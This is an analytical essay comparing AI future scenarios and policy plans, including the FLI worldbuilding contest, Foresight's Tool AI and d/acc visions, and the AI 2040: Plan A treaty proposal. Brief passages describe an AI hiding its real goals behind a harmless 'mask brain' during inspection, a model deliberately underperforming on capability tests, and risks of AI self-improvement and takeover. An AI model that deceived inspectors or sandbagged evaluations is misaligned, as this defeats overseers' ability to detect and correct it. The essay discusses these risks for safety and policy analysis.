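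Entrants had to explain how the world got there with a timeline that gave at least two events and one data point, such as a 25% rise in GDP, for each year from 2022 to 2045. Entries covering fewer than 23 years were at a disadvantage, and those covering fewer than 10 were disqualified. Entrants also described a day in the lives of two people in 2045, answered a set of questions, and made a piece of art, music or video.

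The contest drew 144 teams from 44 countries. Wagner, one of the contestants, reports in *Here are the finalists from FLI’s $100K Worldbuilding Contest* that FLI chose 20 finalists and wanted readers' feedback on them. Eight entries won, and *FLI podcast series "Imagine A World"* introduces interviews about them. One winning team imagined new ways of governing that helped people to coordinate. CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* announced in June 2022 that researchers from two centres that study the future of technology had won second prize.

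A complete timeline contains at least 48 events and 24 data points, far more dated claims than Altman or Amodei has made. Even if each of those 72 claims had an independent 90% chance of coming true, the chance that all of them would is about 1 in 2,000. FLI told entrants that worldbuilding is not prediction, so their worlds had to be believable and consistent, but not necessarily the most likely.

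A wrong date therefore does not invalidate an entry. If a team wrongly predicted that a company would sell fusion power in 2025, the rest of its story could still be plausible unless later events depended on cheap fusion power. Readers need to know which events depend on which, but the timeline rules required only events and data points, not the links between them.

All the entrants assumed that there would be no major war, but Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, months before FLI awarded the prizes. FLI did not specify in its rules how large a war had to be to count as major. If the invasion counts, the assumption behind every entry was already false when the winners were chosen.

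### What the entrants left out

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) required contest entries to combine AGI by 2040 with a good outcome, and at least one entrant found that combination implausible. The entrant said on the FLI podcast that AGI would probably arrive much more slowly than in their own story, and that humanity would probably survive for that reason. They called it "extremely contrived" for AGI to arrive so quickly and for people to still handle it carefully enough.

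One finalist published a long appendix of doubts, including risks that had seemed irresponsible to discuss in a piece for the general public. The appendix also explained a safety proposal that the story had only sketched. Before releasing a powerful AI system, researchers would decode the internal language in which it stores knowledge, then use that language to question it. They might ask whether there would still be people in the solar system in a hundred years if the system had free access to the internet. If the answer was no, the researchers would take it to world leaders and press for a global halt to the riskiest work.

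The appendix also describes a serious flaw in the plan. An AI system that expected an inspection could build a large "mask brain" full of harmless thoughts for the researchers to read, and hide its real goals in a small "shadow brain". The finalist did not know how to prevent this. An early version of the entry accidentally implied that the method was a reliable test of alignment, which the finalist later corrected. The finalist argued that the method could still be useful if it only sometimes produced a frightening confession, because one might be enough to make governments act.

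This is a good defence, but people who read only the story would not have known that the plan needed one. The finalist said the story lacked detail because of the format and left out risks out of a sense of responsibility to the public. We can't tell from one person's account how many other entrants held back. Still, FLI could have asked each team to include in its entry the assumption most likely to fail and the year in which they would find out.

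### A hopeful story from 2023, checked in 2026

The year after the contest, FLI and Metaculus, a website that collects and combines people's forecasts, held a two-day workshop for about 20 forecasters and AI experts. They called the project AI Pathways, a name the Foresight Institute later used for a separate project. Metaculus and FLI wrote four scenarios for 2030. "The Pause Perdures" is the most hopeful of those that avoid superintelligence. In it, society enforces a limit on AI at about the level of GPT-5, which OpenAI had not yet released, and makes wide use of the AI it already has. A group at the workshop wrote a story of how this could happen, and the dates the story gave for several events have now passed.

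| In the story | What happened |
|---|---|
| OpenAI develops GPT-5 in mid-2025 | OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 |
| China is at least five years behind and has not matched GPT-4 by the time of the pause | The Chinese company DeepSeek released a model of about GPT-4's standard in 2024 |
| In 2026, terrorists use AI to blackmail politicians in several countries, and the scandal brings governments together behind a pause | There has been no such scandal and no such pause |

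The group got the product's date almost exactly right, but its mistake about China matters more. In the story, China resists a treaty limiting AI training, then accepts it in return for access to the AI chip supply. A country that is five years behind and can't get chips has good reason to take that deal, but one with competitive models has more to lose by stopping. In RAND's terms, China's weakness was an important and vulnerable assumption, and DeepSeek's model was a signpost that the assumption was failing.

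The workshop's participants also gave only a 15% chance to a requirement to report large training runs by 2026. President Biden signed an executive order with such a requirement in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The milestone would have counted as met in 2024 but not a year later. A policy milestone should specify how long the policy has to last as well as when it has to start.

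### Two futures for 2035

The Foresight Institute published the two *AI Pathways* scenarios in August 2025. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote them after interviewing researchers, technologists and officials. *AI Pathways* introduces them as desirable and realistic futures, but in another announcement the institute calls them starting points for criticism, "not predictions or endorsements". A policymaker can ask whether a proposed law would work in both futures, and a funder can look for projects that would make one of them more likely.

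The first scenario is Tool AI, a future of advanced but controllable systems that help people without acting much on their own. Many of these tools are narrow. One might predict which of a thousand molecules will stick to a virus and leave a chemist to decide which to make. An agent given the same goal might choose the molecules, order the ingredients and run the experiments itself. The scenario explores how many of the benefits people expect from AGI could come from tools.

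Companies would need a reason to build tools when agents can do more. In the Foresight Institute's *Tools or Agents* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute (FLI), discusses incentives, legal liability and design choices. Suppose an agent saves a firm $100,000 a year but does an average of $60,000 of damage to other people, while a tool saves $50,000 and does $5,000 of damage. A firm that never pays for damage will choose the agent. If the law makes the firm pay, the agent is worth $40,000 and the tool $45,000, so the firm will choose the tool. In FLI's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements (with Anthony Aguirre)*, Aguirre has since also argued for limits on access, external guardrails and international cooperation.

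Liability would stop working as an incentive if agents became safe enough or much more useful. It would also work poorly if firms could move to countries with weaker laws. Another difficulty for Foresight's scenario is that people can still lose their wages to tools. The scenario includes national and regional funds that own shares in AI infrastructure and robots and pay dividends to citizens.

Nearly every expert Petrini and Erkers interviewed preferred a Tool AI future, at least in the near term. But a reader of the Foresight Institute launch post commented that only one of 39 people in an informal survey on the same forum had supported banning AI agents. The two results are compatible because the survey implied a permanent ban. A project team member replied that people mostly saw Tool AI as an interim solution that would give society time to prepare and still allow it to build AGI later.

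The second scenario is d/acc, short for decentralised, democratic, defensive acceleration. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed the idea and restated it in *d/acc* (2025). He wants people to speed up technology in general, but especially the kinds that are better for defence than for attack. Air filters in schools and offices, for instance, would protect people from natural and engineered viruses and be of little use to an attacker. Buterin also wants to avoid the concentration of power that could result from relying on one authority to protect everyone.

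In Foresight's version, local systems spread because they make money. A town installs solar panels and batteries and sells power when prices are high. When the national grid fails, the town disconnects and runs on its own power. Local farms and seed co-operatives add to the food supply without replacing large-scale agriculture. Similarly, researchers combine university posts with open-source work and commercial projects so that they depend less on any one institution.

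The commenter on the launch post doubted some of the economics, arguing that batteries are still too expensive to store several days of power and that growing food in containers under artificial light is inefficient. The scenario itself includes "resilience inequality", in which rich communities can afford backup systems and poor ones remain exposed to blackouts. If so, d/acc could decentralise the electricity supply without decentralising political and economic power.

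The Future of Life Institute's *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* (2025) covers ways of combining the two futures. Some parts fit together well, since better defences would limit the damage if someone broke the rules and built a dangerous agent. Enforcement is harder to reconcile, because governments can limit agents most easily when a few companies control the best models, and d/acc is meant to prevent that kind of concentration. Participants in the 2023 workshop faced the same conflict when they considered export controls on AI models. They thought these were among the most promising ways to reduce risk, but also expected the controls to hold back open-source developers.

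### Turning a milestone into a question

Foresight worked with Metaculus to turn key milestones from each scenario into forecasting questions, and offered $5,000 for the best comments on them. Metaculus' *FAQ* explains that its questions should have an objective answer and that it asks people what they expect, not what they would prefer. Before a milestone such as "AI helps professionals without replacing them" can become a question, someone has to choose which professionals to count, how large a loss of jobs would matter, who supplies the figures, and what deadline to set.

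Turning a vision into a forecasting question can change its meaning. In June 2026, 11 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 6% chance that employment in two groups of American industries, finance and professional services, would fall by more than 1% in any single month before 2030. That forecast covers only a sudden drop, so it offers supporters of Tool AI little reassurance about gradual job losses. If employment fell by half a percent every month for two years, about 11% of the jobs would disappear and the answer to the Metaculus question would still be no.

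The wording of a question can also make its answer depend on something other than the event people care about. The 2023 workshop put an 80% chance on a "moderate" AI catastrophe by 2030, and defined one as a disaster that leads at least one senior official from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France to express concern in public. Two equally harmful accidents could be classified differently because a minister commented on only one.

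The site's best-known AI question is when the first general AI system will arrive. In June 2026 the combined forecast of about 1,900 people was February 2033, with a range from 2029 to 2041. According to Longterm Wiki, a single system has to pass a Turing test, show robotic skills and do well on tests of knowledge and programming. Slow progress in robotics could therefore delay the date until years after AI had taken over most office work. Amodei defines powerful AI by what it can do through a computer, so he could expect it much sooner without disagreeing with the forecasters.

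Whether the date is good news also depends on what people want from AI. People who want Tool AI would welcome a delay in AGI until 2041, but people who hope that AGI will cure their illness would not. An outcome that forecasters consider unlikely may still be achievable. The workshop put the chance of a certain restriction on AI software by 2027 at 7%, mainly because participants doubted that governments would act, and a campaign could change that.

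### The chance of an event if a policy is adopted

The restriction would stop language models from sending requests to themselves through an API, the interface that lets one program use another. In 2023 some experts worried that a model could use its own API to keep improving the software that turns it into an agent. The workshop estimated a 90% chance of such self-improvement without the restriction and 67% with it.

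The two conditional forecasts show that the restriction might reduce the risk of self-improvement by 23 percentage points. A single forecast would have hidden this difference. With a 7% chance of the restriction, the overall probability of self-improvement is 0.07 × 67% + 0.93 × 90%, or about 88%, and someone who saw only that figure might conclude that nothing could be done. If the chance of adoption rose to 50%, the overall risk would fall to about 79%. Only five or six people on average answered each question, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

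Even good conditional forecasts can mislead people about what a policy does, because governments don't adopt policies at random. Workshop participants put the chance of limits on computing power at 30% after a moderate AI catastrophe and 10% without one. In a hypothetical example, a policy has those same chances of adoption, and half of all possible futures include an early catastrophe. Without the policy, the risk of a much worse disaster later is 80% in futures with an early catastrophe and 20% in the others. The policy lowers each risk by 10 percentage points, but accurate conditional forecasts would still put the overall risk at 55% with the policy and about 46% without it, because governments adopt it more often in the futures that are already more dangerous.

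Three-quarters of the futures with the policy are then ones that had already gone badly, so their average risk is 55%, compared with 46% for the futures without it. A forecaster who reported both numbers correctly would make a helpful policy look harmful. To avoid this, organisers can ask separately about futures that had already gone badly and those that had not, or ask forecasters to imagine a government about to vote on the policy and compare what would follow from a yes and a no.

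### How quickly dates go stale

Forecasts of AI capabilities have mostly been too cautious. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Someone who expected whatever they promised within six months to take six to eighteen months would have forecast well.

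Todd's own forecasts were also too slow, although many readers had accused him of believing the companies' hype. In March 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but models had reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the figure passed $100 billion in July.

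Shorter forecasts have held up better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Forecasters were fairly close on most other tests, though they underestimated progress on one hacking test by 20 points. Together with Todd's findings, this suggests that people can forecast AI progress about a year ahead and that their errors grow quickly after that. A timeline to 2035 or 2045 therefore needs regular revision.

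*Hurtling through 2026* (2026) offers a better way to write milestones for a field like this. For each of five areas, including mathematics and video, it names one task that AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20% chance. If AI has done most of the hard tasks by August, the forecasts were too cautious, and if it has failed most of the easy ones, they were too bold. A single date for one task would reveal much less. Scenario writers can also revisit their old work. Daniel Kokotajlo, the founder of the AI Futures Project, did so with his 2021 essay in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

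Faster progress affects some visions more than others. Tool AI depends on society choosing tools before agents become hard to give up, and OpenAI's researchers already rely heavily on agents. A law that would have shaped the market in 2025 may now have to dismantle part of it. AI capabilities have advanced faster than forecast, but nothing in Todd's results suggests that parliaments are also moving faster than expected.

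### The five questions

| | Worldbuilding contest | AI Pathways |
|---|---|---|
| Property | AGI for at least five years by 2045, with no major war or catastrophe | People keep the final say over AI tools, or many communities share control and defences |
| Milestone | Two events and a data point for every year | Timelines to 2035, with some milestones on Metaculus |
| Path | Each team's own, with no required links between events | Liability and design choices for Tool AI, profitable local systems for d/acc |
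| Failure condition | None required | None attached to the forecasts |
| Who must act | Nobody | Policymakers, researchers, funders and citizens, without assigned tasks |

Milestones are the strongest part of both projects, and AI Pathways goes further because outsiders can put a probability on some of its milestones and eventually see whether they were met. But a forecast that falls from 60% to 10% has no effect unless someone has agreed to respond to it. A foundation that funds work on Tool AI could commit to a response in advance. It might ask Metaculus whether, by the end of 2029, at least three large economies will make companies pay for the damage their AI agents do. If the forecast is below 10% at the end of 2027, the foundation would move half of its Tool AI funding to d/acc projects, such as air filters and secure software, that would still be useful in a world full of agents.

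## AI 2040: Plan A, a recommended future written year by year

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a story by six authors that runs from the present to 2040. It recommends that the United States and China carry out the policies it describes. The Foresight Institute and the worldbuilding contestants described good futures without asking any particular government to bring them about.

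The group became famous for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI companies race to build superintelligence. The group predicted that such a race would end in human extinction or a permanent concentration of power, and critics complained that *AI 2027* offered no practical way to avoid these outcomes. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarised the new proposal as "slow everything down". The proposal does delay superintelligence, which arrives in 2030 in the group's story if governments don't intervene. But little else in the story is slow, and world output grows about 200-fold in the 2030s.

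### From a deal in 2029 to superintelligence in 2040

Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of both scenarios, outlines the plot in *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

| When | What happens in the story |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States and China agree to stop racing and to put nearly all AI chips where both can inspect them |
| January 2030 | Companies resume training more capable models |
| Early 2030s | Both governments raise a shared limit on AI capability at the same pace, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders |
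| 2033 | Americans start to receive a "citizen's dividend" of $25,000 a year each |
| Mid-2030s | Governments hold AI at about the level of the best human experts, and use it to work on alignment |
| 2040 | Governments give trusted AI systems the final say over nuclear weapons and similar dangers, and superintelligence follows |

Neither government trusts the other, so the deal has to hold even if both try to cheat. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips, and few factories make them. The two governments order these companies and factories to supply only licensed customers, and send inspectors to check. Companies have to publish their AI research so that nobody can hide a dangerous breakthrough, but they keep their trained models private so that a secret project can't copy them. Each country also puts its data centres where the other could destroy them. American ones go to Mongolia,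 within easy reach of China, and Chinese ones go to Canada. Plan A calls this "mutually assured compute destruction".

*AI 2040: Plan A* allows the United States to make wise decisions throughout, but requires every other country to follow its own interests. It argues that China would accept the deal because China is behind and would gain from an enforced tie. This reasoning gets weaker as China catches up, as it did for the 2023 workshop's story of a pause. In the story's 2040, the United States still has 35% of the world's AI computing power and China has 20%. One critic quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), Mowshowitz's collection of responses, expects China to refuse any deal that locks in American superiority.

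### What the authors recommend and what they predict

The group recommends the deal and predicts what would happen if governments signed it, but doesn't expect them to. Most of the story's later dates therefore assume a deal and are counted from when the two countries sign it. Nobody can test the group's figures for the 2030s if the countries never sign, and a deal in 2029 would prevent anyone from finding out whether superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

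Richard Ngo, a researcher whom the group paid to criticise its drafts, argues in an essay called "Selective optimism" that the story is an optimistic forecast rather than a recommendation. He thinks readers can't tell which events the group wants, which it merely accepts, and which it included for realism. His main example is the transfer of power to AI systems. In the story, alignment becomes a science in 2038, people begin to trust AI in 2039, and governments hand over power in 2040. Ngo doubts that most people could understand this change so quickly, let alone consent to it. The group may believe that nothing slower is politically possible, but readers can't learn that from the plot. Ngo advised the group to remove every date after the deal.

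Thomas Larsen, one of the authors, answered by pointing to a supplement that separates the aspirational parts from the realistic ones. According to Mowshowitz, the authors would also prefer a slower handover. He defends the dates, arguing that critics would have complained even more without them. The group could have satisfied both men by counting years from the signing of the deal. The year in the title matters less than it seems to. Alexander writes that the AI systems start building superintelligence soon after the handover only "for narrative flow", and that he would give them until 2100 if they said they needed that long to be sure it was safe.

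Ngo also objects to treating AI as a race between two countries. He expects AI to cause so much trouble at home that both governments will become cautious anyway, and he thinks a treaty would last longer if it grew out of domestic laws. Larsen replies that people in Washington already think in terms of a race, so a plan has to start there. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) still includes a "domestic-first" version in its list of further work, among the rival plans Larsen would most like someone to write out.

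Ngo's third criticism is that the authors are too ready to assume a sudden jump in AI's power. He points out that AI's effects on the world have so far lagged well behind its test scores. Kokotajlo replied that AI companies' revenue had grown faster than *AI 2027* predicted.

### Scenario scrutiny

*AI 2040: Plan A* combines a set of policies with a story written to find out where those policies would fail. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* explains the method. Someone proposing a policy tries to write a detailed, plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. After each event, the writer asks what would happen next and whether everyone in the story is acting on their incentives.

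One of the group's examples is AI liability, the policy that would persuade firms to choose tools over agents in Foresight's Tool AI future. In this example, an American company in 2027 is using its newest AI system to speed up its own research 50-fold, but doesn't know whether the system is aligned. A Chinese rival is two months behind. The American company may lose control of the system if it continues, but it will lose its lead if it stops. Liability may have prevented some risky product launches earlier, but it does little to settle this decision.

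Supporters of liability can reply that they are worried about a different danger, such as criminals misusing AI, which courts would have time to deal with. The group accepts this reply. The two sides then know that they disagree about which dangers are coming, and can argue about that.

The method also exposed a gap in Plan A, which was meant to have the two countries agree on a pause before either had an AI system that could write software better than any human. The writers realised that inspectors would need verification technology that nobody had built, so they added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it. In a 2026 update, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median forecast for a similar milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write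 code. By that forecast, it will probably come before a deal signed in 2029, so the pause could come too late.

A plan that survives scenario scrutiny can still be a bad plan. The group compares the story to a builder's blueprint, which a client should ask to see but which is not enough reason to hire the builder. A detailed story can also mislead its own writers, because people tend to overestimate the chance of events they can easily picture. One reader, citing American tariffs, also pointed out that political leaders do not always follow their incentives.

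### Chips, speed and money

The group estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing AI chips. Large data centres are hard to hide because they can cover as much land as a small city and use a whole power station's output. Sales records lead to most of the other chips. After a deal, inspectors could test this estimate by comparing the number of chips they had found with the number the factories had made, but the result would be wrong if a factory had falsified its records. The missing 1.5% could also be a large number of chips. If there were 20 million advanced chips in the world, it would be 300,000.

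Alexander reports that the group calculated a secret Chinese project using the country's hidden chips would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion, a burst of AI self-improvement that ends in superintelligence. Calculations like this depend on how much a shortage of chips slows research. Larsen's best guess is that with a tenth of the computing power, an intelligence explosion would take six times as long, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

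Why six times slower, and not ten? Research effort falls by less than a factor of ten, because chips are not the only thing that researchers need. But to reach the same capability with a tenth of the hardware, they need better software, and each improvement is harder to find than the last. If research effort falls by a factor of r, and b measures how quickly improvements get harder to find, then the slowdown in the group's model is roughly

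slowdown = r^(1/(1+b)) × 10^(b/(1+b))

When b is zero, the slowdown is r, and as b gets larger, it approaches ten. For example, if r is 4 and b is 1, the slowdown is the square root of 40, or about 6.3.

Larsen attributes most of the uncertainty to how little anyone knows about the current rate of software progress. AI companies could help by giving similar teams different amounts of computing power for six months and comparing what the teams achieve. But the results might not hold once AI systems do most of the research.

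The story's economic figures would be harder to test. The citizen's dividend rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for a steep fall in prices. The size of that adjustment could depend heavily on the choice of price index. Suppose a family spends half its money on housing, which stays at the same price, and half on goods that become 99% cheaper. The family's original purchases now cost about half as much in total, so by that measure a given income is worth about twice as much as before. By a geometric average of the price changes, which is also a standard method, it is worth ten times as much. Forecasters would have to choose a price index in advance for anyone to be able to check the $1.6 million figure.

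Pethokoukis (2026), in *Superintelligence soon*, finds the economic argument weak even if one accepts the technological one, and wonders how far this undermines the recommendations. Mowshowitz also thinks the growth figures are too optimistic, but he thinks the plan would survive much slower growth. He is right about the inspections, since governments can count chips even if the economy isn't growing. But growth also pays for the dividend, and without the dividend, voters who had lost their jobs to AI might turn against the deal.

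### How long the deal can last

AI 2040: Plan A does not expect the deal to last forever, so it recommends that governments use the time it provides within a decade or two. Arms treaties tend to break down. START and New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, held for a few decades, but New START was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. A secret project might also catch up eventually. And as chips and software improve, a university laboratory may one day train an AI system that now requires a giant data centre, and inspectors cannot watch every laboratory.

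The group published a supplement listing the plan's assumptions, so critics can change one and work out what follows. Larsen also explains which details matter. In the story, companies resume training in January 2030, once both governments are satisfied that nobody can steal the models. The date is unimportant because the governments could wait longer, but the plan needs them to agree eventually on whether theft is possible. As a signpost for this assumption, they could pay experts to try to steal a harmless model every year.

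AI 2040: Plan A describes how the deal might fail, and in these accounts the monitoring often works but people ignore it. Regulators defer to the companies they oversee. Officials approve a risky AI system because they want their programme to succeed. A leader decides to race ahead and dares the others to stop him. A reader could therefore object that human conduct is the plan's weakest point and that nobody can verify it. An inspector can report that a thousand chips are missing, but someone still has to decide whether that is a clerical error or a secret project.

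To deal with this problem, Plan A relies on self-interest and openness rather than good character. A country that cheats risks losing its data centres. Because research is public, scientists at rival companies can object to a dangerous experiment when the regulator does not. These safeguards should deter deliberate cheating, but they do less to prevent wishful thinking, since an official who misreads a warning doesn't expect to be punished for it.

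Governments could decide beforehand which events would require action, so that officials have less to interpret. Buterin proposes something similar for the wider argument about slowing AI down. People who fear AI and people who think the fear is exaggerated would agree on a list of triggers, such as unemployment above 25%. If enough of them occurred within a certain time, everyone would become more open to a slowdown. Both sides could accept this because each expects events to prove it right. Mowshowitz likes the idea in theory but asks who would make such an agreement and why anyone would honour it, since people have already crossed many supposed red lines with little thought.

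### The "dry tinder" objection

Tom Davidson objects that the deal would make its own collapse more dangerous. His Forethought essay, *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, compares the world to a city that stops a fire at its gates, then builds huge structures of dry wood to study the fire.

The wood stands for computer chips. Under the deal, companies largely stop improving their software from about 2030 but keep adding hardware. The world's AI computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Davidson assumes that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster, so a 100-fold increase makes it 25 times faster and a 10,000-fold increase makes it about 600 times faster. An intelligence explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033 and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040. A cheating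 country could also switch to any of the published algorithms that the deal had banned.

The multiplier for 2040 could be anywhere from 150 to about 4,100, based on Larsen's interval of 3.5 to 8 for each tenfold change. Some experiments take a week no matter how many chips are available, so researchers might not be able to make a year's progress in a day. But even if it took them a month, governments would have very little time to react.

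Under Plan A, each side could enforce the deal by destroying the other's data centres. Davidson doubts that a government could detect cheating and strike quickly enough, and doubts even more that it would choose to strike. Suppose the United States cheats. If China attacks, the United States will strike back and both countries will lose their data centres. China would also have to destroy American chip factories and robots to prevent the United States from rebuilding, and the attack and retaliation together could destroy most of the physical economy. If China doesn't attack, it will start the new race from behind but keep its economy. Nuclear deterrence works because fear of retaliation discourages countries from attacking, but under Plan A the same fear could discourage China from enforcing the deal.

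Davidson leans towards doing the reverse at first, limiting chips and letting software improve slowly. Governments that changed their minds could add chips later, whereas few would agree to destroy chips they already had. But a secret project can steal software more easily than hardware. More hardware would also let companies build large models that reason in readable text, which are probably safer than smaller models whose reasoning nobody can read. Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer and remains sympathetic to Plan A. Larsen would like a version of the plan that relies mainly on limiting computing power, which he thinks would be easier to enforce.

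People's views of this objection will depend on how dangerous they think AI is without a deal. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 99% has little to lose from a faster intelligence explosion later, but the risk is much more serious for someone who puts the chance at 10% and doubts that an explosion would happen at all with today's chips.

### When to pause and when to go on

One of the supplements is a roadmap for alignment research. The authors call it a very rough draft, and they wrote it for a less cooperative future called Plan C. In Plan C there is no treaty, and one responsible company leads its rivals by between a month and a year. The authors think the most likely result of Plan C is arguably that misaligned AI takes over anyway. The roadmap has four phases:

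1. **Preparation** lasts until AI makes the work of AI researchers about three times faster.
2. **Mitigation** begins when AI systems are capable enough to cause serious harm by deceiving people, and also capable enough to be very useful in safety research.
3. **The pause** begins when AI systems have the ability to take over both AI research and safety research, whether or not anyone can yet trust them to do so.
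4. **After the handover**, AI systems that people have come to trust manage the development of their successors.

The company can start the pause earlier if it has a large lead. It can also slow down early if its rivals advance mainly by stealing its work, because slowing down would slow them too. It might go beyond the usual threshold without handing over if it had alignment methods it trusted for more capable systems, or if safety research had stalled because the AI systems weren't capable enough to help. The plan also allows for desperate cases, in which the safety team can't stop the company from training stronger models.

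It would be easier to tell when the pause should begin than when it should end. To decide when to begin, evaluators could give AI systems a set of real safety research projects and count how many they completed. Ending the pause would require knowing that the systems would make their successors at least as trustworthy as themselves, and nobody has a test for that. AI 2040 expects that real companies would build increasingly capable systems without ever deciding to hand over to them, and would lose track of events as the work became too fast to follow. Under Plan A, governments would have years to develop a test, while the company in Plan C might have only months.

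### Seven conditions at 80%

For Plan A to work as written, roughly seven things have to go right. The American government must seek a deal, China must agree to it, and inspectors must find nearly all the chips. No secret project can catch up, and the deal must last until 2040. Researchers must solve alignment by then, and governments must hand over power only to AI systems that deserve it. If each of these independently has an 80% chance, the chance of all seven is about 21%. At 90% each it would be 48%, and at 70% only 8%.

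The conditions are not independent. Suppose that in half of all possible futures, governments take the dangers of AI seriously, and each condition has a 95% chance. In the other half, each has a 65% chance. The average for each condition is still 80%, but the chance that all seven hold rises to about 37%, because successes tend to occur together. If all seven always succeeded or failed together, that chance would be 80%. But some conditions work against each other. Waiting longer gives researchers more time to solve alignment, but it also gives the deal more time to collapse. Conflicts like this can push the overall chance below the 21% it would be if the conditions were independent.

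The plan might also do some good if only some of it worked. Ryan Greenblatt, another author, thinks inspections and open research would help a great deal even if governments did the rest badly.

The authors' own estimates are no more encouraging than the 21%. They give governments a 5 to 20% chance of adopting something like Plan A, and Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if they do. Together, these imply a 4 to 17% chance that governments adopt the plan and avoid total catastrophe. According to Lawfare, Kokotajlo has already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt it. Semafor compared the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders put aside politics and greed. Kokotajlo told Semafor that the group aimed for careful analysis rather than persuasion, and that he hoped more politically skilled people would write something more inspiring.

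Marius Hobbhahn, an AI researcher, at first felt that "too many low probability things have to go right", then decided that this reflected how hard the problem was. The authors make a similar point when they ask critics to compare Plan A with the best existing plan and not with "some hazy but pleasant fantasy". They briefly describe four alternatives:

- **Plan B:** The United States sabotages rival AI projects to gain time.
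- **Plan C:** The leading company spends its lead on safety.
- **Plan D:** Everyone keeps racing.
- **Plan S:** Governments halt the development of more capable AI altogether.

A vague plan also depends on conditions, even if nobody has listed them. "Beat China", for example, leaves open what the winner would do with its lead and how China would respond. A reader who multiplies seven probabilities for Plan A without doing the same for its rivals will make Plan A look the worst because it is the most detailed.

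However, the comparison has to include what happens if the plan fails. Suppose Plan A has a 21% chance of full success, and the world still has a 10% chance of a good outcome if it fails. The total chance of a good outcome is 21% plus a tenth of the remaining 79%, or about 29%. That is better than a rival plan with a 25% total chance. But if Davidson is right that a failed deal leaves the world in more danger, the chance of a good outcome after failure might be only 2%. The total would then be about 23%, which is worse than the rival plan.

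### The five questions

Under Plan A, nearly all AI chips are in places where rival governments can inspect them, and outsiders could check this more easily than the plan's other properties. American and Chinese officials who distrust each other could still agree on a count. The shared limit on AI capability is harder to check, because companies could disagree about which tests to use and a model might deliberately do badly on them.

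Plan A's milestones run from the deal to the handover, and the earliest are the most useful, as in the IEA's energy roadmap. Plan A describes the path between them in much more detail than Amodei's essays or the Foresight Institute's scenarios do, and the assumptions behind it are public. The path is weakest at the beginning, where the American government becomes wise only because the scenario needs it to.

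If one country breaks the deal, Plan A calls for its rival to destroy the offender's data centres, but it has no similar rule for abandoning the plan itself. Nate Soares of MIRI, who doubts that Plan A would work, hopes that trying it would produce enough alarming evidence to make leaders switch to Plan S. The two governments could write that switch into the deal. For example, if inspectors had not accounted for 95% of the world's AI chips within two years of signing, both countries would stop training more capable models until the inspectors had done so.

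The American and Chinese leaders would have to act once there was a deal, but some of the work has to start before then. Alexander says the technology for monitoring data centres would take one to two years to get ready, and he has recommended grants for organisations developing it. For inspectors to have it when a deal begins in 2029, somebody has to fund a full-scale effort by 2027 or 2028.

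## Viatopia: a vision that names conditions instead of an end state

The story in *AI 2040: Plan A* stops at about the point where superintelligence arrives. William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research group Forethought, thinks nobody knows enough yet to say what people should do with the world after that. In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (MacAskill, 2026), he proposes aiming first for "viatopia", an intermediate stage at which society is "on track for a near-best future" even if nobody can yet describe that future.

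"Viatopia" means "by way of this place". The idea is that people can put themselves in a better position before they know where they want to end up. A teenager who doesn't know what career she wants can still get a good education, and lost hikers can climb to where they can see the terrain.

### The argument against utopias and against piecemeal reform

MacAskill expects superintelligence to change the world more than the steam engine or electricity did, and much faster. If people have no goal, markets and rivalry between countries will determine what follows, and he sees little reason to expect a result anywhere near as good as it could be. According to Brobin (2026), in *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, he argued in earlier essays that the best possible future is probably a very narrow target, so society is unlikely to hit it by accident.

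MacAskill rejects the idea of working out what a perfect society looks like and aiming for that, because people have tried it since Plato's *Republic* and many of their utopias now look like dystopias. Each generation was confident in its vision but made mistakes that were obvious to its descendants. A utopia designed today would probably look just as bad to later generations.

The opposite response is to do without a grand vision and fix the most urgent problems one at a time. The philosopher Karl Popper called this "piecemeal engineering", and the futurist Kevin Kelly later named it "protopianism". MacAskill thinks the approach has considerable merit in ordinary times, but compares it to hill-climbing. A walker in fog who always steps uphill will reach the top of a hill, but perhaps not the highest one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists about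 ten challenges that advanced AI could bring, including AI takeover, highly destructive technologies, the treatment of digital minds and the ownership of space. If these arrive together, a reformer has to decide which to tackle first, and the rule of fixing the most urgent problem doesn't settle whether AI should go faster, to cure diseases sooner, or slower, so that institutions can keep up.

MacAskill concludes that people should aim for conditions that would be useful whatever the destination.

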